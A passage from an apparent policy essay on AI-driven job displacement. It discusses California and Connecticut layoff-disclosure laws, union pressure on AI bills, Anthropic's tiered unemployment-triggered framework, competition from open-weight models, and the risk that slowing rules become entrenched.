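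Connecticut's disclosure law took effect in October 2026, and California's will take effect in July 2027. California's law adds information about AI to layoff notices but doesn't change the size of layoff that requires notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). More fundamentally, these laws cover dismissals, whereas the payroll data on young workers point to jobs that employers never filled, which don't trigger layoff notices.

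Unions played a large part in California's legislation. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders told Newsom his decisions on eight AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed only some of them. One new law forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an AI system's output. The law covers AI used to manage workers, so a human manager may still dismiss a team because AI can do its work. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members, which would have come closer to giving workers a say in adoption.

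Workers with a say in company decisions could influence details that a legislature cannot foresee, such as which checks a person keeps and who benefits from the time saved. In the American Compass discussion, Griswold cited research suggesting that companies with workers on their boards make larger and smarter investments. But the effects are greatest for young people whom a firm never hires, and they have no say in its decisions. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also propose legal protection against "expertise theft", which would give workers more control over how others use their skills and creative work. If that protection covered employees' corrections to an AI assistant, it could slow the training of AI replacements, but employers might make consent a condition of the job.

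### Anthropic's plan for slowing displacement

Anthropic's June framework matches policies to three levels of disruption in the United States, with unemployment as the main trigger.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5%, with workers changing jobs rapidly | investment accounts for all, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants |
| 2 | about 10%, as in a severe recession | longer unemployment benefits, aid for the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs |
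| 3 | above any historical peak | long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public stakes in AI companies |

Most of these measures compensate people instead of steering the technology. The exception is in the second tier, where Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It cites Korinek and Stiglitz's theory that steering is justified when redistribution works poorly. The framework does not specify the rules. They might limit how many jobs a firm could automate in a year, or tax firms that exceeded the limit.

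The trigger could also come late. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them lose their jobs or never find one. That would be a disaster for the age group, but it would raise overall unemployment by at most 1.6 percentage points, from 5% to 6.6%. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but it does not say what level of any of these would justify slowing displacement.

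Anthropic insists that the rules must apply to every firm, because any firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. This claim is convenient for a company that earns money from rapid adoption, because Anthropic can keep selling at full speed until a government acts. The framework also puts much of the responsibility on legislators and on the businesses that buy AI. But a company that only wanted to avoid restraint would be unlikely to ask for binding rules on its own industry or to name taxes on AI use as a possible source of revenue.

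The claim also applies best to a refusal to automate work that customers want to automate, since those customers would have the strongest reason to leave. It is less convincing for some other measures. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and blocked most biology questions without waiting for a law, so it can bear some costs alone. A default that made people more productive while keeping them involved might attract customers.

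### Competitors and open-weight models

Suppose that one developer serves 30% of the businesses that want to automate a certain job, and that it finds a way to refuse them. If 90% of those businesses move to another supplier, then

reduction in automation = 30% × (1 − 0.9) = 3%

The large developers could do far more if they all acted together, but an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell might break competition law, and it would not affect open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated from benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A firm that lost access to a closed model for some kind of work might therefore have to wait only a few months for a substitute that nobody could withdraw.

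The three-month gap is an average over many tests and may be longer for a particular occupation. A firm also has to run the model, connect it to its records and take responsibility for its mistakes. The gap may depend partly on access. Anthropic blocks attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities because it fears those abilities would spread to models without safeguards, and if the blocks work, some competitors will take longer to catch up.

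This problem affects rules for employers much less. A State University course needs a human instructor whether the alternative is Claude or a model the university downloaded for free. Retention credits also apply regardless of which model an employer uses. A tax on the tokens developers sell would not cover a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, although a tax on computing hardware could.

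Employers face competition as well. Sigelman warned in the American Compass discussion that slowing adoption would put American industry at a disadvantage to foreign firms and ultimately hurt American workers. That danger is serious for work that can move abroad, such as software development or bookkeeping, but small for schools and hospitals. This may be one reason the strictest rules so far concern teaching and medicine.

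### Rules that outlast their purpose

Clark's main worry about policies that slow AI adoption is that they are hard to remove. He told the American Compass panel that they become entangled with other regulations until the result is "very hard to unwind", and cited nuclear power as a case that nearly everyone regrets. He preferred to start by collecting better data on where AI is spreading, then let society use the data to decide whether to slow or speed up adoption in particular professions.

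The history of licensing supports him. Anthropic's framework cites evidence that licensing requirements reduce employment and raise prices without a corresponding benefit, yet they have lasted. California's rules on human teachers also spread within two years from community colleges to schools and the State University. Legislators did show some restraint, dropping broad limits on educational technology from the schools bill over concerns about how it would work in practice.

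Waiting can do harm that is just as hard to reverse. Cass drew the comparison with globalisation. Some economists now think countries should have adopted it more gradually, even if it was a good idea, because people who could not adapt quickly suffered so badly. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told Fortune that American aid for workers displaced by trade after NAFTA failed because the benefits were too hard to get. A government that waits until layoffs begin to design such a programme may repeat the mistake.

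Acemoglu and colleagues include path dependence among the market failures that may hold back pro-worker AI, and Amodei's argument for advising customers also depends on it. Each year that firms automate, they build software and management around having fewer people. A legislature can in principle repeal a bad law in one session, but a profession that stops training beginners for five years will lack experienced people for much longer than that.

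The choice of measure can reduce the risk on both sides. South Korea's employment credit was due to expire in December 2025, which forced the government to reconsider it, though it then extended the credit to the end of 2028. Anthropic expects to drop some of its early proposals if human labour permanently loses much of its value, because they would tie people's income to jobs that no longer existed. A ban has no such natural end, and it gains defenders. The union that sponsored the State University law represents 29,000 staff, who would have good reason to oppose its repeal.
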